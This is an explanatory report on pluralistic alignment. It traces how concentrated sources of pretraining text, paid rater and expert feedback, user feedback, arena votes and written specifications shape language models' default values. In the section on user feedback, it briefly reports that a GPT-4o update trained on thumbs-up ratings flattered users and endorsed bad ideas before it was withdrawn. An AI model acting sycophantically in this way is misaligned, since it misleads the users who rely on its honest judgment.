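# How concentrated training data and human feedback affect pluralistic alignment

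## What pluralistic alignment is and what human input it needs

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train or design AI systems to reflect or serve people with different values. It is part of AI alignment, the field that aims to make systems act on human intentions and values, and most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers usually train such a model towards one averaged set of preferences. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that averaging treats disagreement between people as noise, and they proposed three aims for a model that would use it as information. All three aims need input from people: what they have written, which answers they prefer and how many of them hold each view. Much of that input reaches developers through a few companies, contractors, platforms and other models, so it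 matters where in training the input can become narrow.

### One question, three kinds of answer

*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) shows how the aims differ, using the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether governments may moderate what people post on social media.

Under Overton pluralism, the answer presents the range of reasonable views. An answer about moderation would include the views of the many people who object because it endangers free speech, others who accept it as a way to prevent terrorism, and a few who think misinformation makes it necessary. Under steerable pluralism, somebody specifies a perspective and the model follows it faithfully. If the perspective puts free speech first, the model opposes all moderation, and if it puts security first, the model accepts the removal of terrorist content and threats. Under distributional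 pluralism, each person who asks gets one short answer, and across many people the answers occur as often as a stated population would give them. In Sorensen's illustration, 45% of answers are "yes, for public safety", 32% are "no, to protect free speech", 9% are "yes, to prevent misinformation", and the rest express other views.

The first name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use it for the set of all reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional condition as

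P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group of people whose answers serve as the standard. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the right side is the share of those people who give it.

A model that does well on one aim can do badly on another. A chatbot that sets out the same three positions every time covers the range of views well, but it may give the 9% view as much room as the 45% view, a risk of false balance that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A distributional model shows any single user only one position, and it repeats a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it. Someone has to decide which perspectives a steerable model may adopt, and steering by a broad label such as nationality can produce stereotypes. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always meet all three aims, so they recommend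 matching the aim to the use. They recommend distributional pluralism for simulating survey respondents, for example, but not for customer support.

Wu and Bodhwani treat whose views define success as a separate choice. The people chosen, called the reference population, can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A model can represent one reference population well and another badly. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size answer yes to a question. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall rate of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A claim that a model is "representative" can be checked only against a specified group of people, yet only 29 of the 70 works in their review named both an aim and an empirically grounded group to test it against.

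### Where human judgment enters training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The objective penalises the model for giving low probability to the token that follows. If writers answer a question one way twice as often as another, a model that fits their text well will tend to do the same. Sorensen and colleagues suggest for this reason that pretraining may favour distributional pluralism, although the population it would match is the people who wrote the text. These writers supply the first human judgments, mostly without thinking about training a model. Developers supply more when they choose sources and design filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that keep a web page if its language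 resembles Wikipedia's, which makes one style of writing the test of quality.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers correct this in post-training, which begins by training the model to imitate example answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Whoever writes the examples decides what a good reply looks like, including how far it should take sides on a contested question. Models can also write the examples, as they did for most of the roughly one million used in Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024.

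Writing an ideal answer is slow and comparing answers is much easier, so the next stage collects preference data. A rater sees a prompt and two or more candidate responses, usually from a model, and picks the best one. The data reflect the judgment of the rater and of the client or project manager who writes the rating instructions. Ziems and colleagues note that these people often decide which values the raters should apply. Somebody also selects the prompts and the models that write the responses. A rater who thinks that governments should moderate only during elections cannot express that view if none of the responses mentions elections.

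Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, to the raters' choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, and r(a) and r(b) are their scores. The chance that a rater prefers a depends only on how far r(a) exceeds r(b). Equal scores give an even chance, a one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, because adding ten to every score leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. A score therefore measures how good an answer is only relative to other answers.

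The formula also leaves out who chose what. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer *a*. The best-fitting lead for *a* is the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. The lead would be the same if all 100 raters were unsure and each had a 70% chance of picking *a*, so it can't distinguish firm disagreement from shared uncertainty. No new people are involved at this stage, but the developer makes a consequential choice by fitting a single score for everybody.

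In the optimisation step the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is the step that gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of this step, and the weight λ sets how strongly the change is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, a model may drift into answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The developer picks λ and the prompts for this step. A large λ preserves more of what the model learned from pretraining and the example answers, and a small one gives the raters' scores more influence, but changing λ doesn't broaden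 the human input.

Two further methods, AI feedback and written specifications, reduce the role of raters. With AI feedback, a model instead of a person compares or scores the answers. Human judgment then comes from whoever writes the judging instructions and, indirectly, from the people whose text and ratings shaped the judging model. A written specification describes how the model should behave. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers against written principles and rewrites them. Ziems and colleagues argue that both constitutional AI and AI feedback shift decisions from the many contributors of data to "more centralized authorities", meaning the judging model and those who prompt it. That seems to describe correctly who decides, though the people drafting a specification could consult as many others as they liked.

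According to Lambert, leading developers in 2026 repeat these stages over many rounds, and some combine separately trained specialist models; Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra draws on more than ten. Developers also use a growing share of post-training to reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. No program can check an answer about government and social media, so for contested questions the model still depends on text, examples, preferences and written rules.

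### Which input each kind of pluralism depends on

Overton pluralism depends above all on a wide range of views. The views must occur in the training text, or the model has little to draw on, and among the candidate responses, or raters cannot reward them. People also have to judge which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues propose surveying a population, grouping similar answers into clusters, and polling people again on whether each cluster is reasonable, with a minimum level of support. This requires many views but not an exact count of who holds them. Ordinary preference data can be enough if the reward favours covering many views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used RLHF to train a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas earlier work had combined several models.

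For steerable pluralism, a developer who wants the model to answer as a given community would needs feedback that records which person or group gave it, because pooled scores discard that information. Published text can partly substitute for this feedback. For example, a model can learn what a utilitarian would say from what utilitarians have published. But if a group publishes little, or is mostly written about by others, the text may yield a caricature. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for evidence that steering moves the model towards the group's observed answers and not merely away from the model's default.

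Distributional pluralism has the most demanding requirement, which is the frequency of each answer in the reference population. Pretraining text shows only how often people write something, so one prolific author can outweigh a thousand people who never post. Ratings show how often raters chose something, which matches the population's choices only if the raters are representative of it. The remaining source is surveys with a known sampling method. Sorensen and colleagues concede that for many open-ended questions no such frequencies exist, and Wu and Bodhwani add that dividing a population more finely leaves fewer respondents in each group to estimate from.

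These differences help explain a disagreement about what post-training does. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice survey and personality questions, and nearly all the pretrained versions came closer to the human distribution of answers. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent loss of diversity is largely a change of form, because a post-trained model gives one longer answer that covers what the original model would have said over several attempts. Both findings can be true, since a multiple-choice question leaves no room for a long answer with several views and so can show a loss of distributional pluralism but not a gain in Overton pluralism. Even if Lake and colleagues are right, a summary of the original model's answers can be no broader than those answers were.

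### Concentration and unrepresentativeness

Concentration means that a large share of an input comes from few sources, but the term is ambiguous unless it specifies whether those sources are institutions or people. Institutions are the companies, contractors and platforms that decide which data to collect and keep, while people are the individuals who write the text or make the comparisons. The number of institutions and the number of people can vary independently. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for its preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, while Meta recruited about 15,000 participants in five countries for its Community Alignment dataset, although a single institution ran each project.

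Concentration can also come from texts, when a few websites or many copies of the same documents make up much of a training set. It can come from models too, when the same few systems write the example answers, supply the candidate responses or act as judges. Thousands of raters may then be choosing only among the kinds of responses one model produces.

Representativeness, a separate property, is how closely the people sampled, or the model's answers, match the reference population. A large sample can still be unrepresentative. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, an open dataset in 35 languages, but Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and their median age was 26.

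Two hypothetical cases further show how these properties differ. In one country, a single company runs the only chatbot. It draws a random sample of 3,000 adults, persuades nearly all of them to take part, and shows them candidate responses that cover the main positions on social media moderation. The company controls all the input, but if half of the country's adults hold a view, the share in the sample will usually be within about two percentage points of 50%. The danger is what the company may do later, since it alone chooses the questions and can cancel the next survey.

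In another country ten companies compete, but all ten buy ratings from one contractor, which uses the same 500 people for all of them. In that country 60% of adults favour some moderation, but only 30% of the raters do. Each company collects its own comparisons and fits its own reward model, yet all ten models will tend to score the anti-moderation answer higher. They agree because their data comes from the same raters, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. An eleventh company with the same contractor would repeat the error, but a different set of raters could correct it even if only one company hired them.

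## Who supplies training text and human feedback today

The present supply matches neither of those hypothetical countries. In each channel, a small number of institutions decide what to collect or keep, but the number of people who produce the material ranges from a few named authors for written rules to hundreds of millions of users for chat logs. How well those people represent anyone is the hardest question to answer, because developers and their suppliers publish little about them.

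### Text from the web and from publishers

The best-known shared source of pretraining text is Common Crawl, a small American non-profit that regularly downloads billions of web pages and lets anyone copy them for free. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, Stefan Baack examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the text that OpenAI assembled for GPT-3 in 2020.

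Common Crawl collects part of the web, prioritising sites that many other sites link to, and the result is heavily English. According to the organisation's statistics, English has made up over 40% of the pages in recent years, and Hindi, which about 600 million people speak, about 0.2%. Competing developers who start from this collection inherit the same proportions unless they correct for them. The largest companies also run their own crawlers, but they no longer publish the composition of their training text, so outsiders can't tell how much they still depend on Common Crawl.

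The most detailed counts of who makes training datasets come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group that traces datasets to their sources and licences. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited almost 4,000 public datasets covering 608 languages. The text datasets were mainly for post-training. Organisations in North America and Europe created the datasets containing about 93% of the text tokens, while organisations in Africa and South America created those containing less than 0.2%. The number of languages and countries represented had grown greatly since 2013, but the distribution across them had hardly become more even.

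These figures describe the institutions that assemble data more than the people who write it. If a laboratory in California compiles a Swahili dataset, its tokens count as North American. The figures still matter for pluralism because whoever compiles a dataset decides which texts go into it.

Website owners also have some control, and they have begun to use it. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away from all or part of it, although compliance is voluntary. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative checked 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used text collections, including C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl from 2019. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of all tokens in C4, but 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sites. A developer who obeys robots.txt requests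 therefore loses well-edited text much faster than the rest. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

Some owners restrict access to their text so they can sell it. Reddit told prospective shareholders in early 2024 that it had signed data licences worth a total of 203 million dollars over two to three years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, was worth up to 250 million dollars over five years. Licences of this size favour wealthy developers and publishers with large archives, most of them in English. A local newspaper or a forum in a minority language has less to offer a buyer who pays by volume, even if its writers hold views that are rare elsewhere.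 Developers that own social media platforms do not need such licences to use the posts on them. Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI trains on posts from X.

The contents and use of licensed text remain largely secret. The public may learn that OpenAI has an agreement with a publisher, but not how many articles the company used in training or how often. In the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic assessment of what developers disclose, companies averaged 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the most heavily scraped web domains. These summaries make concentration among websites easier to see, but developers don't have to describe the writers, so it is still almost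 as hard to tell how representative those writers are.

### Paid feedback: from general raters to experts

Post-training relies on people whom developers pay, usually through an outside company. In 2022, OpenAI could still describe these people in some detail. It hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and it published its screening criteria and a small survey of the contractors' backgrounds. That scale is no longer typical, and the work itself has changed.

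Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president of the American data company Mercor, describes three stages of human data work in 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the training-data industry. People first labelled things such as stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Then they supplied preference data for RLHF. Now Mercor recruits PhD holders and mathematics olympiad medallists to write solutions and set the criteria for scoring them.

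The latest change happened because no program can test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can test code. Josh Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how AI companies have tried to create such tests by paying professionals to write down what makes work good.

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers and found an elaborate division of labour. One contractor writes a request that a user might make, along with a rubric (a list of criteria that a good answer must meet). Others review the rubric, score answers against it or write an ideal answer. Some projects require a "stumper", a request that the current model fails. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out an invented company for days, producing emails, minutes and forecasts that a model can later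 practise on. According to 硅星人Pro, a rubric for a difficult task can have 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100.

A rater who compares two answers makes one judgment about those two texts. A rubric can be applied to every answer a model tries on a task, so its writer's idea of a good answer may count thousands of times. But a rubric's standards are written down, so a reviewer can point to a criterion they disagree with, which they can't do with a bare preference label.

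Most of this expertise is occupational. According to 硅星人Pro, OpenAI and Anthropic work through fields such as finance, law, cybersecurity and science roughly in order of economic value. Dzieza found advertisements for a wide range of occupations, including chefs, archivists, police sergeants and wildlife-conservation scientists. But recruiting from many occupations does not ensure a range of moral or political outlooks. A panel of excellent tax lawyers, for example, may have quite different views from the public on matters outside tax law. Vendors can also recruit for cultural knowledge when a client requests it. One advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain its slang and social norms.

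### The companies that sell it

Three vendors stand out, and each depends heavily on a few buyers for its revenue. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service that matched engineers with technology companies. In July 2026 The Information reported, citing the company's financial documents, that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

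Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, so Mercor would have kept roughly 180 to 250 million dollars of the gross 614 million. It has continued to grow, and CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports new investment of 750 million dollars in November. In a post quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, chief executive Brendan Foody claimed a gross annual rate of 3 billion dollars and work for "every frontier lab". Both are a founder's claims, made on the day of a funding announcement. If the second is even approximately true, competing AI companies are buying human judgment from the same supplier.

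Surge AI is older and more private. It grew large without outside investment, as Palazzolo and Weinberg reported in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*. Market researcher Sacra's profile *Surge AI* puts its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and attributes the growth mainly to about a dozen AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. This customer list overlaps heavily with Mercor's.

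Scale AI was once the dominant supplier. In June 2025 Meta, one of its customers, paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49% of the company. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* credits the purchase with transforming the market. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang moved to Meta to work on its most advanced models. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reports, citing a person familiar with the terms, that Meta would hand its voting rights in Scale to Wang. Wang still chaired Scale's board in July 2026, when the company announced a new chief executive (Scale AI, 2026). Meta formally holds a minority stake, but Wang has had a leading role in both companies.

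Several of Meta's rivals stopped buying from Scale after the deal. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that Scale later cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves leading AI developers and turned more towards businesses and governments. Scale says it still supplies many of the major laboratories. The loss of these customers probably reduced Meta's potential influence over its rivals' data, but it did not clearly reduce overall concentration, because much of the work seems to have gone to Surge and Mercor.

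Newer vendors make the market somewhat less concentrated. Handshake, originally a job site for students and graduates, passed $1 billion in annualized gross revenue in 2026, and Micro1 reached $500 million, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Inc. Russia. China has a growing industry too, with vendors such as UniPat and Humanlaya. The two markets may soon overlap, because Mercor wants Chinese model developers as clients and plans to open an office in Asia (The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). There are no reliable market share estimates, because some vendors report gross revenue and others net, many annual figures are only one good month multiplied by twelve, and AI companies don't publish what they spend on each supplier.

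### Few vendors, many workers

The three large vendors, Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, draw on many people. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their combined pay at more than $4 million a day. Sacra estimates that Surge has about 50,000 contractors. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and says on its website that 15 billion human decisions have been used to train models.

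These totals can't be added or compared directly because Mercor's figure covers people active in a given week, whereas Scale's may include anyone who ever registered. More importantly, a vendor's total doesn't show how many people worked on a particular model, let alone on its answers to contested questions. Dzieza describes one Mercor project where several hundred people shared a channel, but a small specialised team could write all the rubrics for another project.

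There may also be fewer independent groups of workers than vendors. Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?* reports that Scale asked Mercor to find 1,200 software engineers in early 2024, so a laboratory that bought from Scale could have been getting Mercor's recruits. Individuals can also sign up with several platforms at once. Mahapatra told 硅星人Pro that a client can commission a dataset for its exclusive use, while other datasets go to more than one laboratory by agreement. Vendors have a strong incentive to resell, as Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80 to 90% on ready-made data, according to Inc. Russia. Real suppliers therefore resemble the hypothetical contractor who supplied the same raters to ten competing companies, although no one has published how much feedback any two models share.

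### How recruits are chosen and what they are told

Vendors select people largely on criteria other than how well they represent a population. According to bianet, applicants typically begin with a video interview conducted by an AI avatar, which assesses their technical answers and their speech, including pace and filler words. Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2% of applicants. Successful applicants sign a contract, pass a background check and install software that monitors their computer while they work.

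This process favours people with credentials who speak fluently on camera. Projects start at short notice, stop without warning and often require faster work for less pay as they go on, so the people who stay tend to be those who need the money and are free to work whenever tasks appear. The weak job market for graduates means there are many such people. Neither bianet nor Dzieza describes any attempt to balance recruits by age, religion, politics or country. That may hardly matter for a spreadsheet task, but it matters more for a project like the one given to Katya, a former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed under a pseudonym. She had to score real conversations between users and a chatbot, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was suitable. Many of the users appeared to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, and nobody had asked them what tone they preferred.

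Time pressure also makes it less certain that paid feedback is human. Vendors forbid contractors to use AI because they are selling human judgment. Yet one retail expert told Dzieza that she used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help write stumpers after the time she was allowed for a task fell from eight hours to three and a half. It is not known how common this is. Some automation is also official policy. The chief executive of the data company Snorkel AI told Reuters that human experts there design scenarios and rubrics while models do much of the quality control.

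Workers could not fill in the missing information. Managers refer to the buyer only as "the client", and projects have code names. Workers who figure out whose model they are training may not tell even their colleagues.

Developers disclose little about the people who supply their training data and feedback. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the models' training and safety tests, lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the sources. Anthropic also says there that it engages workers through data platforms for tasks such as choosing between answers, and that it expects those platforms to pay and treat them fairly. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Neither card states how many raters took part, where they lived, how they were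 chosen or how often they disagreed. OpenAI disclosed more about the raters for InstructGPT than it does in this card about those for GPT-5, which hundreds of millions of people use.

### Feedback from users

The company that runs the most popular chatbot has the largest body of human reactions to AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, reports that about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. WildChat, one of the larger public collections, contains about one million conversations in all. Users give feedback when they rephrase a question, abandon a chat or press the thumbs-up button, and a company with few users can't easily buy an equivalent.

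Whether a conversation enters training depends mostly on a default setting. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) reviews the policies of six American developers and concludes that all six appear to train on consumer chats unless the user objects. Business customers generally have stricter terms. Anthropic had been an exception because it did not train on ordinary consumer chats, but in August 2025 it asked users to choose whether to allow this and began keeping the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. People who keep the default may differ from those who change it, but no company reports how.

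User reactions can change a model considerably, as an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed in April 2025. For the update, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Soon after the release, users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Drawing ratings from a very large group of people did not protect the model from people's shared liking for agreement, and OpenAI alone decided how much the ratings counted.

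Public voting sites seemed to open human feedback to everyone. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a ranking, and the prompts and votes are also valuable training data. A company receives the prompts that the site sends to its models, so it gets more data if it enters more models or if the site shows them more often.

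*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) estimates how unevenly Chatbot Arena's data was distributed, based on about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, an average of under 0.4% each. The paper attributes the gap to the site sampling some models more often than others, removing older models, and allowing private testing, in which a company enters several unreleased versions and publishes the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

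Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on varying amounts of data from the site. Raising the share of this data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that access to the voters' prompts is an advantage, at least for pleasing those voters.

LMArena, which operates the site, rejected much of the criticism. It said that every provider could submit models for private testing, that companies which submit more models naturally receive more tests, and that the paper had undercounted open models by leaving out families such as Llama and Gemma. It also objected that the large training gain was measured on 500 prompts by an AI judge, not by human votes on the site. This last objection is fair and limits what the experiment can show. The other replies concern whether the rules treated companies fairly, and do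 not change the fact that volunteers' input went mainly to a few large companies.

LMArena has since become a business. It raised $100 million in May 2025, began selling evaluations to developers later that year and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. The percentages Singh and colleagues reported describe the earlier period and may not hold under Arena's current rules. The site's millions of voters remain self-selected and mostly anonymous, and nobody can say which population they resemble.

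### Written guidance

Written specifications have the fewest authors. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, replacing a short list of principles borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the company, Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith, also a staff philosopher, wrote significant parts. Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made major contributions. Anthropic asked outside experts and several Claude models for comments but kept the final decision.

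OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which its employees have drafted and repeatedly revised since May 2024. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from businesses that build on the model and from individual users. It also sets defaults for matters on which people disagree, such as how to discuss a controversial political question. OpenAI has invited public comments, and in 2025 it compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people, but its staff decided which suggestions to adopt.

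A handful of employees at each company write these texts, so authorship is clearly concentrated. The texts are still more open to scrutiny than any other input, because anyone can read them, compare versions and object to a sentence. Both companies also let others reuse the wording freely. If smaller developers do so, the same few employees would shape models that neither company owns.

Published principles still leave many decisions to whoever applies them. OpenAI has said that it uses the Model Spec to guide the researchers and trainers who produce feedback, but contractors score answers using more detailed project instructions, which neither company routinely releases. The contractors can't describe these instructions either. Under one Mercor agreement that Dzieza saw, workers may say only that they provide expertise in a given field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models.

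## How the make-up of training text shapes a model's default values

By the end of pretraining, a model already gives some answers to a contested question far more often than others, and its training text largely determines which. These tendencies are its default values, meaning the views in its answers when nobody asks for a particular perspective. Post-training with contractor feedback and written rules can change these values, but the effort required depends on what they were at the start.

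### From text frequencies to likely answers

Pretraining teaches a model the frequencies in its text, so anything that alters those frequencies also alters the model's answers. Suppose 20% of the web pages discussing a policy oppose it and the rest support it. A quality filter keeps 60% of the supporting pages, many of them from newspapers, but only 30% of the opposing pages, many of them from forums. Opposing pages then make up about 11% of what remains, although nobody meant to remove an opinion. Licences and crawler restrictions can shift the frequencies in a similar way.

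Developers also decide how much text to include in each language. If 70% of Arabic pages but only 20% of English pages take a certain view, 20.5% of all pages in a collection of the two languages take that view when 1% of the pages are Arabic, and 30% do when 20% are Arabic. A question in Arabic makes continuations that resemble Arabic text more likely, so a model's answers don't simply reflect the average across languages. But a model trained on little Arabic text tends to rely on patterns from the dominant language.

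Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied how pretraining text shapes what a model generates about different cultures. They used OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining text can be searched, and had it complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality was probably eating or wearing, 300 times for each of 110 cultures. They then searched the training text for each food and garment, and counted it as memorised for a culture if the text linked it much more strongly to that culture than to others. By this test the model had memorised 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes it named. Many of the others were generic, such as T-shirts, or belonged to another culture, such as kimonos for Koreans. The model named more memorised items for cultures that appear often in the text, and none for some that appear rarely.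 Food and clothing are not values, but it seems likely that a model with little text about a group's opinions would also give generic opinions or those of another group.

### Why a rare view needs a large reward

Post-training starts from these probabilities. The optimisation step of RLHF, with its KL penalty of weight λ, has an exact solution. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state it in a form equivalent to

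π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and π(y) is its probability after training. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we divide the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b:

π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ)

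Training thus multiplies the starting odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on λ. If a question has two possible answers, with a starting at 1% and b at 99%, the factor must be 99 for a to reach 50%. This requires a reward advantage of λ·ln 99, or about 4.6λ. The required advantage is about 2.2λ for an answer that starts at 10% and 9.2λ for one that starts at 0.01%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

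How large 4.6λ is depends on the λ the developer chooses. If 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer, its advantage under the Bradley-Terry formula is about 0.85. With λ set to 1, this raises the answer's probability from 1% to only 2.3%, and it would reach 50% only if 99 of 100 raters preferred the answer. With λ set to 0.1, the same advantage raises the probability from 1% to 98%. So in principle, a weak penalty lets raters override almost any starting probability.

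Another practical obstacle is that the reward model can score only answers that the model writes. If the model writes eight answers and a view has a 1% chance of appearing in each, there is a 92% chance that none contains it. At 0.01%, even a thousand answers would probably all omit it. Developers can raise the view's probability before the optimisation step by writing example answers that express it, but they have to know that the view is missing.

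### Comparing models that learned from different text

The ideal experiment would be to train the same model several times, changing only the mix of training text, and then measure each version's values. This is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models.

An early study, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024), tested four models on 30 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes. The researchers chose 303 respondents each from Egypt and the United States, matched by sex, age, class, education and marital status. They then told the models to answer as each of these people would, in English and in Arabic. A score of 100 means that every answer matches the real respondent's, with partial credit for a near miss on an ordered scale. The scores exclude questions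 on which the matched Egyptian and American agreed. All four models matched the Americans better, averaging 59 for them and 47 for the Egyptians.

Comparing two of the models comes close to a controlled test. LLaMA-2-Chat was trained mainly on English text, and AceGPT-Chat is a version of it with further training on Arabic and English text.

| Survey and language of the prompt | LLaMA-2-Chat | AceGPT-Chat |
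|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Egypt, English | 48.0 | 46.2 |
| United States, English | 63.9 | 54.6 |
| United States, Arabic | 62.3 | 51.1 |

The extra training brought the model nearly five points closer to Egyptians when the prompt was in Arabic. In English, its score for Egypt fell slightly, although the share of exact matches rose from 25.6% to 28.8%. The clearest change was in its score for the United States, which fell by 9 to 11 points, so the training moved the model away from Americans more reliably than it moved it toward Egyptians. The proportion of Arabic was not the only difference, because AceGPT also had more training on different material. A third model, mT0-XXL, was trained on a more balanced mix of languages and did no better on Egypt than the others, but it differs from them in many other ways. The study therefore supports an effect of language mix but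 does not measure its size.

Later work has examined the training text directly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families whose training data hardly overlaps. It used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, but every collection had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in a test on news articles.

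Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, in the documents and in the models' answers to statements from European voting-advice websites. The two sets of positions correlated strongly (r = 0.88), and for most of the models the match appeared before any post-training. We would expect this if the text causes the positions, but nobody tested that by retraining the models without the left-leaning documents. Pretraining is also not solely responsible. The example answers used in OLMo 3's post-training had about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although political content was rarer there than in the pretraining data.

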